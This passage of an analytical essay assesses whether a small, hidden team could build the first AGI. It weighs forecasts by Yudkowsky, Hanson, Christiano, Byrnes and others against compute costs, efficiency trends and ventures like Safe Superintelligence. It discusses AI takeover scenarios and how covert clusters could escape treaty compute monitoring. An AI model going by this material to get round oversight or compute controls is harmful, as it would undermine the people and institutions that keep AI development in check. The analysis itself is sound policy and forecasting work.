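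The post annoyed a lot of people. The critic who supplied the missing sentence complained that half the examples dated from a period Yudkowsky had disowned long ago, and thought Yudkowsky was still roughly right that progress would be sudden, local and require little compute. Another reader replied that disowning a prediction does not remove it from one's record. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that a mixed record comes with working on a new subject, and that people who never make large claims only look more reliable. Garfinkel later agreed that he had not properly argued for his conclusion about deference, but he still thought Yudkowsky's record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

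### Did Christiano call the forecast a failure?

Christiano's judgement is the most quoted on small teams, though it is sometimes misquoted. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he named the two of Yudkowsky's predictions that he thought most relevant to how science works. One was that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle they have since found. The other was that a few people, rather than a big industry, would build the first real AI.

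Byrnes at first described this as Christiano calling the small-group view a failed prediction. A reader pointed out that "incorrectly" in Christiano's sentence applies to the Higgs boson, not to the small-group view. Byrnes changed his text to say that Christiano had offered the view as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement, but he still thought Christiano meant readers to see it as a failed prediction.

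Christiano was clearer in the comments under Jotto999's post, where he wrote that the prediction "isn't yet settled" but that the trend was plainly against it. He said that AI projects now cost billions of dollars, and that nine people taking over the world with AI looked "if anything even more improbable and crazy" than it had in 2008. Because nobody has yet built AGI, the prediction is more accurately described as improbable than as disproven.

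He had other reasons besides the size of the budgets. Many laboratories had roughly equally good methods, and none had got far ahead of the basic recipe. Most of the differences between their results came from how much each was willing to spend. Much of the profit would go to the companies that supplied the computers. He thought the debate had moved from a small team in a basement to whether a company worth $10 trillion could grow explosively to $300 trillion, which he used as a stand-in for the whole world.

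Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, defended small teams. He recalled that OpenAI had about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 for GPT-3, and suspected that nine well-chosen members of the staff could have made 80 per cent as much progress. He said that in software, ten people quite often outperform a thousand. Christiano estimated that well under ten people worked on GPT-2, and probably under ten on GPT-3, not counting work on shared infrastructure. But neither model was anywhere near able to take over the world, and later projects were larger.

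Habryka also suggested that a small team might pull ahead by using AI to write its code. Christiano answered that this was closer to Hanson's UberTool than to Yudkowsky's basement, except that the companies making such tools were selling them to everybody. Ten months later Davis counted about 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view and said he had moved away from it over the past year, though he still expected small groups to stay within about twelve months of the leaders.

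Christiano thought that, overall, Yudkowsky's view had held up better than Hanson's in their 2008 disagreements. To him, Yudkowsky looked unusually good on whether AI would need separate engineering for each subject, and Hanson looked unusually bad on how soon AI would come.

All these scorers worked from memory or old texts, and they already knew what had happened. Jotto999 complained that Yudkowsky mocked the forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, without keeping a scored record of his own. Davis added that asking whose view was "less surprised" is a poor substitute for such a record, since people can nearly always explain afterwards why their own view fits. The same doubt applies to 1a3orn's method, which used exactly that question, although a case as lopsided as Cyc is hard to explain away.

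Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on one bet. Christiano gave an AI an 8 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so someone who had trusted the two men equally on this question should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Christiano had expected the result to be mostly noise. The bet concerned the speed of progress, not who would make it, though both systems came from very large companies.

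### What Yudkowsky admitted

Yudkowsky's website asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. In a 2021 essay, he made fun of his younger self as "a certain teenaged futurist" who had predicted in 1999 that a seed AI would take off in 2020 and that nations would fight with nanotechnology before 2015. He wrote that the futurist had been "plainly and simply wrong", which at least made the error easy to notice.

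These admissions cover the dates, but he has also written about abandoning the plans behind them. According to Garfinkel, the main fault he discussed there was that the plans had ignored how hard and how important it would be to make an AI safe. He did not say that the team had been too small or the computers too weak. So he retracted the plan to build a seed AI quickly but kept his account of how someone might build one.

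In 2017 Yudkowsky thought events had supported that picture. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero had learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and had become stronger than the earlier version that studied them. Yudkowsky wrote that it had thrown away centuries of human Go knowledge and improved as a result. He understood Hanson to believe that the need for such accumulated knowledge would hold back a single AI. Hanson replied that this was very small evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without that knowledge.

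Go suits Yudkowsky's argument unusually well, because a computer can play millions of games against itself and always knows who won. 1a3orn thought later systems were evidence against the argument, and said that programs for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 needed human examples to get started. That is true of DeepMind's StarCraft program, but OpenAI's Dota 2 program learned by playing itself, with some rewards that its makers designed by hand. Language models are the better counterexample, since their makers train them on a large share of everything people have written. AlphaGo Zero did show that a new method could make a great deal of human expertise unnecessary in one field within days, though it was not a basement project.

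In a September 2021 group chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), Yudkowsky said he had been surprised by how little complexity deep learning systems needed before they began to generalise, and by how fast they improved with more compute. He could now imagine a system reaching human level or somewhat beyond without recursive self-improvement "or other of the old tricks" that he had thought necessary for fast progress when he argued with Hanson.

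He thus admitted an error about the mechanism, which matters for small teams. Recursive self-improvement was supposed to let a few people with modest computers overtake everyone else, because their program would do most of the work. If a system instead becomes capable when somebody adds compute, the advantage goes to whoever has the most. Yudkowsky drew a different lesson, saying that reality had turned out further from Hanson's position than his own had been. In another discussion that year, he claimed to have come off better in the debate. He has a good case on how general a simple system can be, but 1a3orn's three verdicts for Hanson still stand on the claims that would have kept the gains inside one small project.

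Yudkowsky was more grudging about compute. He told Ngo in 2021 that many of the interesting recent results had come from people using huge amounts of it, far more than in 2008, and that if AGI came soon it would probably come the same way. But he blamed this on "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science". 1a3orn suggested that the most Yudkowskian response possible would be that everyone had been too stupid to program a human-level AI on a 2008 computer.

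He revised his forecast of what the builders would use, adding that people's limitations are also facts, and often stable ones. He still held that, in theory, a clever enough person could build AGI with much less. The record since 2008 can't refute that claim, because it shows only what actual researchers managed. The claim is also no help in planning a project unless the planners are that clever.

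### From the basement to DeepMind

Yudkowsky also changed his mind about who would build AGI, with very little comment. In the 2021 chat he expected that, if AGI came in anything like the present world, DeepMind would have it first and somebody else would follow within a year. Two years on, it would start to reach Facebook's AI researchers, hobbyists at home and intelligence agencies that had stolen the code from one another. In his 2011 account the people in the basement made the breakthrough, whereas in 2021 he expected small players to get AGI last, as a copy of a large company's work.

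He still wanted the important work kept secret within a small group. He hoped more AI companies would stop publishing, and that DeepMind would let its researchers form closed groups that hid their results even from most of their colleagues. He thought that if 150 employees knew an idea, some would end up discussing it with outsiders over a beer. He would have liked to do his own research with five particular people at Anthropic, walled off from the rest of the company.

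In 2000, Yudkowsky wanted secrecy mainly because he feared that opponents would stop the project. By 2021 his reason had changed to fear of imitators. He expected the first group to need perhaps two years to make its AI safe, and thought that publishing the steps along the way would let a second, third and fourth group catch up within months. He expected one of them would then run the system at a dangerous level. This argument applies whatever the first group's size or funding, as long as its lead is easy to lose. That assumption is closer to Hanson's view of how technology spreads than to the self-contained project Yudkowsky had defended against him.

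MIRI gradually gave up on building AGI itself, and it is hard to date the change. In 2006 it was still asking for money on its website to create a self-improving AI. In 2011 it was preparing to recruit a team, and Yudkowsky joked at Jane Street that it was the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosion". It then worked for years mostly on the mathematics of making an AI safe, which it thought somebody had to solve before anyone ran one. At the end of 2020 it announced that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

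By the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky saw no workable path to a good outcome. He had a few ideas he might test, but testing them would take a sizeable closed machine-learning project staffed by people he could trust, and he did not think anyone could run one. When a participant asked whether the problem was technical or social, he said it was technical, because he thought even a handful of well-coordinated projects could not make an AGI safe enough, soon enough, to stop the next group from building a dangerous one.

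On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced in an ostensible April Fool's post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", as Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. MIRI had begun by trying to build AGI before anyone else could start a nanotechnology war. In January 2024 it made government policy its first priority, ahead of research, and said that it wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

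MIRI openly gave safety reasons for the change. Money may also have mattered, since by 2021 a charity of its size could not have paid for a frontier training run. But Yudkowsky did not attribute the change to a discovery that small teams can't build AGI, so the change is not an admission that the old forecast was wrong.

### Limits on small clusters

In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for governments to shut down all large clusters of the graphics processors that train most AI models, and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. 1a3orn took such proposals as a sign that he had changed his mind about compute, because a ban on big clusters would predictably push researchers towards better algorithms. That seems only partly right, because Yudkowsky also wanted governments to cap the compute anyone could use to train an AI, and to keep lowering the cap as training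 methods became more efficient. He had come to see large clusters as the immediate danger, but still expected smaller ones to become dangerous later.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues proposed very low limits in 2025. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, suggested that it should be illegal to keep more than eight of the best 2024 graphics processors without international monitoring. MIRI's researchers published a draft treaty that November. It would require countries to monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and restrict research into more efficient methods.

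Sixteen H100s have about one fifty-thousandth of New Carlisle's computing power. At that site's cost per chip, they would cost about $770,000, less than two years of the Singularity Institute's spending on salaries and visiting fellows at its 2011 rate. An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that AI uses, so 16 of them running continuously would need about two years to reach the amount of compute the treaty bans, and about twelve to train the example language model of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a cluster is too small to compete with OpenAI today, but the limit makes sense if the treaty has to last for decades, or if somebody finds a method that needs far less compute.

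These proposals still guard against a few people building AGI with modest hardware, but as a precaution. A government can sensibly guard against something it thinks unlikely, particularly if one failure would be fatal, so the low thresholds are weak evidence that Yudkowsky or his colleagues still *expect* a small team to build the first AGI.

Reviewers disagreed about how much else had changed. In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk, Clara Collier wrote that roughly the first two thirds of the book retell a story Yudkowsky had mostly worked out between 2005 and 2008. *IABIED* (2025), a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, listed a sudden intelligence explosion ("foom") among the things that Yudkowsky and Soares "used to" argue from. Collier called an intelligence explosion a key part of MIRI's story, but *Contra Collier on IABIED* disputed that. If the reply is right, MIRI's case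 for danger no longer depends on a small team building AGI in secret, and applies equally to a giant company that builds an AI it cannot control.

### Bostrom, Goertzel and Hanson

Bostrom had less to revise, since in 2014 he had declined to say how large the winning project would be. In 2025 he proposed what he called open global investment, in which one or more companies would develop AGI under government rules, and people and countries around the world could buy shares in them. He considered this plan imperfect but more practical than copying the Manhattan Project or CERN, especially if AGI was close.

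Bostrom did not present the plan as a correction of *Superintelligence*, but it makes sense only if the builders are companies that need outside money. A lone hacker would have no reason to sell shares to the public, and investors around the world would get nothing from the hacker's success. Bostrom had also once thought that governments would probably want to nationalise a promising project, and he now wanted to make a seizure less likely. His sentence about the hacker was cautious enough that he need not withdraw it, but it no longer matters to his plans.

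Of these forecasters, Goertzel has kept the most of his original view. He argued in 2023 that language models would not become AGI by themselves, though they might be useful parts of an AGI system, and he continued developing a new version of OpenCog. In early 2024 he thought it plausible that human-level AGI was three to eight years away. OpenCog's old roadmap had put it between 2019 and 2021, but only if the project had enough money, so missing those dates did not require him to give up the design.

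Goertzel still wants the work to be open and spread across many computers that no single company controls, but he now thinks it needs more hardware. In 2024 SingularityNET, the organisation he leads, announced a $53 million investment in a network of supercomputers. That is more than twice what he had once wanted for a five-year project, but only about 0.14 per cent of what New Carlisle had cost by October 2026. His design would have to work with far less compute than the leading companies use, and he is still betting that it can.

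Hanson's view of local takeoff changed little. In *AI risk, again* (March 2023), written when ChatGPT had alarmed many people, he described the worriers' scenario much as he had in the debate, as one small venture stumbling on a single extremely powerful innovation. He countered that ventures and innovations have historically stayed small compared with the whole economy.

Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, gave a similar scenario much less than a 1 per cent chance. He argued that very large single advances are rare, as are technologies that improve almost every ability and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A technology with all three features should be rarer still, but how much rarer depends on whether the features tend to occur together. For example, a project with a very large advance has more reason than most to keep it secret.

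The scale of modern AI has weakened Hanson's argument much less than Yudkowsky's, partly because Hanson measures a project's size against the world economy. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is far more than a team in a basement could spend but less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output. By Hanson's measure OpenAI is a small venture, and he would be as surprised to see it outgrow everyone else as he would be if a basement team did.

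## Could a small hidden team still do it?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, predicts in *Foom & Doom 1* that a small group working on a new kind of AI will build superintelligence with few resources and essentially no warning. He wrote this in June 2025, when companies were spending billions of dollars a year on language models. He guessed that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance expected those models to keep improving smoothly until they became superintelligent.

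### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes thinks the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, runs more or less a single learning method that begins with random connections and produces most of human intelligence. The method must be simple enough for the genome to encode. People invented farming, computers and rockets with the same basic brain design as their ancestors on the savannah, who needed none of these things. So a learning method that reaches human ability exists, though nobody yet knows how it works.

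Byrnes claims that language models do not use this method. He says they get most of their ability by imitating what people have written, which takes them quickly to the level of existing knowledge but leaves no clear way to go much further. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but Byrnes doubts that a language model trained on no grammatical text would do the same. He also doubts that language models will ever found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. The essay states this belief without arguing for it, and most of his disagreement with other researchers comes from it.

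Byrnes thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch with the new method, but that researchers would more likely use about ten of Nvidia's H100 chips for a couple of weeks. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his estimate comes to 2 × 10²² FLOP, which ten H100s running at full speed would complete in 23 days. One commenter put the price of 3 × 10²³ FLOP at roughly $200,000 in 2025. At that rate, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000, less than the Singularity Institute was spending each month on visiting fellows in 2011. Tens of thousands of people and organisations could afford it, and ten H100s would fall below the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft treaty.

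This figure depends on Byrnes's view of what the brain computes. Twenty years of life would take three times as much computation as Byrnes allows if Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed is right, and 3,000 times as much if Bostrom's upper estimate is right. At Bostrom's upper estimate, the training run would cost about $40 million, so a few hobbyists would need a rich backer to pay for it.

Finally, Byrnes thinks that once the new method does anything impressive that language models can't, superintelligence will be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away and will arrive within two years, perhaps within the same week. He says the scenario *AI 2027* puts millions of person-years into the same gap. He compares the new AI to DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human but little more to go far beyond it. Developers could also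 give an artificial brain more neurons, run it faster and copy it.

Fifteen people could supply 30 person-years in two years. But Byrnes does not count the research needed before that work could start, which he expects to be difficult. He says researchers are already doing it, experimenting with toy models and publishing their papers and code. A small group would then be finishing work that many others had begun, as in Bostrom's account.

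The team Byrnes imagines would also be hidden mainly because few people were interested in its work. It would need no customers and little money from investors, so it could reach superintelligence before releasing anything. Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes does not rely on recursive self-improvement. He thinks an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already be good at nearly everything else, so the dangerous part of its rise in ability would be over by then.

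### Why nobody has found it yet

One objection, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that somebody would already have found such a powerful method if it existed, because companies have had an enormous financial reason to look. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably nuclear chain reactions. Suitcase wheels are a poor comparison, because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year trying to improve luggage. Chain reactions are a better comparison, because physicists had to understand the atomic nucleus before they could produce one, and AI researchers may be missing a similar piece of understanding.

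Byrnes also used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to solve since 1859, to argue that a very hard problem can still have a short, elegant solution. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled it. This supports his point that able people can miss a solution for a very long time. It is also evidence against his prediction that humans will find the new method, with language models remaining research tools comparable to a search engine. If AI finds the method, the companies with the best AI and the most chips to run it are likely to get there first. Byrnes said he was not sure he would care if this happened, because the world would be equally dangerous afterwards, but it matters a lot to whether a small team could win.

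The brain's example does not show that a few people can find the method. Byrnes himself points out that researchers have not yet explained how the cortex learns, despite decades of work and billions of dollars.

### Would it work on a large computer first?

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objected in more detail in the comments. He expects a bad version of any new method to appear before a good one. The bad version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, so it would first become useful on a large cluster. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would have used far more hardware to train a system that could automate much of AI research. Developers could also combine an early version with language models, which would make progress more gradual.

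Byrnes replied that an early version would not impress anyone, because language models can already do so much. By the time it could do something new, its makers would be nearly finished. He also thought that imitation would make the new AI worse. If Alice's brain made her repeat whatever Bob said in the same situation, she would learn less than if she could stop and ask him what he meant. Finally, he argued that a gradual rise needs an obstacle that takes a long time to remove, and he could not identify one. Greenblatt answered that making the method a thousand times as efficient would take a long time.

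They also disagreed about what the board-game programs show. Greenblatt estimated that going from the level of a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times as much compute. If the same were true of Byrnes's AI, and ten H100s brought it to the level of a skilled human, a team would need 300 to 3,000 H100s to make it strongly superhuman in the same time. At New Carlisle's cost per chip, that is $14 million to $144 million. A small company might be able to raise this, but its computers would no longer fit in a basement.

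Another commenter argued from evolution, which keeps a change only if it is useful or at least harmless. If the brain's method consists of twenty innovations, most of them probably helped on their own, so an AI with only some of them should be somewhat useful. Someone else replied that engineers also developed the steam engine gradually, but a person who copied a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece was in place. Researchers copying the brain could be in that position, but they would then have to work on most of the pieces without knowing whether they had got them right.

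Greenblatt gave about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI. His question is narrower than Byrnes's forecast, which allows two years. He thought the huge investment in AI was about two-to-one evidence against the basement scenario. Someone who had given it a 50 per cent chance should therefore lower it to 33 per cent, but someone who had given it 90 per cent would still be at 82 per cent.

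AlexNet is weak evidence for both sides. Three people changed the field with it using cheap hardware, but it was nowhere near AGI when it attracted the industry's attention, and large companies then had years to outspend its inventors. Byrnes's argument requires the new method to nearly reach AGI before the industry notices it.

### What efficiency gains do for a small team

A small team might not need a new kind of AI if the existing kind became cheap enough. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold a year. They put 179 models on a single scale of ability and assumed that

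*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *C* is the model's ability, *F* is its training compute and *b* represents the quality of its methods. They measured *k* by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first and taking the exponential gives a factor of about 5.9.

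The uncertainty is large. The central estimate was about fivefold, fourfold or twentyfold a year, depending on which generation of Meta's models *k* came from, and the full range ran from no gain to fiftyfold. The formula also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one.

The table shows how the cost of a $1 billion result would change if computing prices stayed the same. In the last column, the largest training budget grows 2.4-fold a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues found up to 2023.

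| Years later | Fourfold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year | Twentyfold gain a year | Leader's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $250 million | $167 million | $50 million | $2.4 billion |
| 2 | $63 million | $28 million | $2.5 million | $5.8 billion |
| 3 | $16 million | $4.6 million | $125,000 | $13.8 billion |

At the central estimate, Goertzel's $25 million would be enough to get the result after about two years, and the $2 million that Yudkowsky once imagined spending on a supercomputer would be enough after about three and a half. So a small team that knows the latest methods can repeat a leading company's work fairly soon. But the leading company uses the better methods too, and by the third year its $13.8 billion would buy 3,000 times as much effective compute as the team's $4.6 million. If the leader had already built AGI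 at the start, the small team would be reproducing it at a lower cost. Frontier spending has recently grown even faster than the table assumes. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The small team also has to know the methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs and training techniques reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or less than twofold a year. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they did not test the later stages of training, so this does not contradict the sixfold estimate. But better designs and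 techniques contributed only about 24 per cent a year, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to win through clever design on a small computer.

### Anthropic's figures

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a rare public account of how much compute the company uses. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that were the most capable of their time, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan attributed most of the recent gains to better algorithms but still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

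At the 2025 price of $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $67 million. A cluster of 10,000 H100s working at 40 per cent of full speed would finish it in about nine and a half months. *How to Catch a GPU* could not rule out a hidden cluster of that size. It could also be hidden among many other clusters, since Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute is probably not used for frontier AI.

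In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the figure really bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish new training methods, assuming that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A's designers had thought, so a pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute behind AI models, pointed out that "most" models need not include the strongest. He guessed that Anthropic's top model might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that reproducing it with the newest methods would still take about 10²⁶.

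A pause would remove the small team's main disadvantage, that the leaders keep advancing. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a team with a thousandth of the leaders' compute would reach the point where the leaders had stopped in just under four years. This probably overstates the danger, because many of the improvements come from the leaders' own experiments, which a pause might also stop.

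The cost of experiments also makes it expensive to be first, even if the final training run is cheap. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, a group with equally good researchers but a thousandth of the compute for experiments would progress about 22 times more slowly, and would need 285 times as much labour to keep up. Nobody has tested the formula across such a wide gap, and a new learning method might be much easier to study on small computers. For language models, though, the formula gives some idea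 of how much cleverer the small team would have to be.

Anthropic now treats the results of those experiments as secrets, so a small team may not be able to get them without paying to run the experiments itself. When the independent evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company was trying to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A small team can therefore follow quickly only if the methods leak, someone publishes them, or the team rediscovers them.

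### Two small companies that tried

John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games Doom and Quake, founded Keen Technologies in 2022 with $20 million from investors. His reasoning was much like that of the early forecasters. He thought the code for AGI would probably be tens of thousands of lines, not millions, and that one person could conceivably write it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, joined him in 2023. By 2025 Keen had a handful of researchers, and Carmack was publicly demonstrating a robot that, though far from AGI, watched a screen through a camera and learned to play Atari games with a real joystick. He was investigating how a machine can learn from limited experience in real time, which is close to what Byrnes thinks language models lack.

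Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence is a better test of the small-team idea, because it has far more money. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started the company with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to release nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. The company raised $1 billion that September, when it had ten employees, and another $2 billion in 2025, when it had about twenty. The Wall Street Journal reported that it discouraged employees from mentioning it on LinkedIn and asked job candidates to leave their phones in a container that blocks radio signals. Gross left for Meta in the summer of 2025, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

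In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that AI was returning to an age of research, in which ideas would matter more than scale. He noted that AlexNet had needed two graphics processors and the transformer no more than 64. He argued that his company's $3 billion went further than it seemed, because larger companies spend so much on products and on serving customers. This is quite a change from 2017, when he told Musk that no amount of cleverness would produce AGI on computers that were too slow. But he was not proposing to work without large computers, and his company had raised 120 times Goertzel's five-year budget.

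Neither company had produced a rival to the leading language models by the end of 2025. A year later the strongest public models still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This is weak evidence against Carmack, because he is working on something else and has spent very little by the industry's standards. Sutskever is also hard to judge from outside, since he planned to release nothing until the work was finished. His company is small and secretive about its results, but it is expensive to run and well known in the industry.

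### Can AI agents replace the missing staff?

In 2026, a small team can use AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) to do work that once needed many more people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Research has sped up by less, because researchers also have to decide what to try and wait for experiments to finish. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, estimated that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic only about 1.6 times as fast.

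OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Such agents could take over a good part of a small team's routine work, but the team would still need people who could tell when the agents had failed.

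The agents are also expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, more than four times what Goertzel had expected to pay each member of his team. Ten people using agents at this rate would spend $6 million a year on them, more than his whole annual budget. The Singularity Institute could not have come close to affording this, but a well-funded start-up could, and the agents may be much cheaper than hiring enough engineers to do the same work.

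Agents do not give a small team much of an advantage over a large company, which can use the same agents in greater numbers and try its own best models before anyone else. Research with agents also still requires experiments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that research driven by AI used about 12 per cent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July. If agents produce more ideas than people do, their owners need more chips to test those ideas. Tadepalli argues that growth in research compute explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and puts AI's own share below half, while METR puts it at 80 per cent.

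A hidden team that rented agents from OpenAI or Anthropic would be sending its code and ideas to the companies it hoped to beat. It could instead run an openly available model on its own machines, but then it would have to buy more hardware and accept less capable agents.
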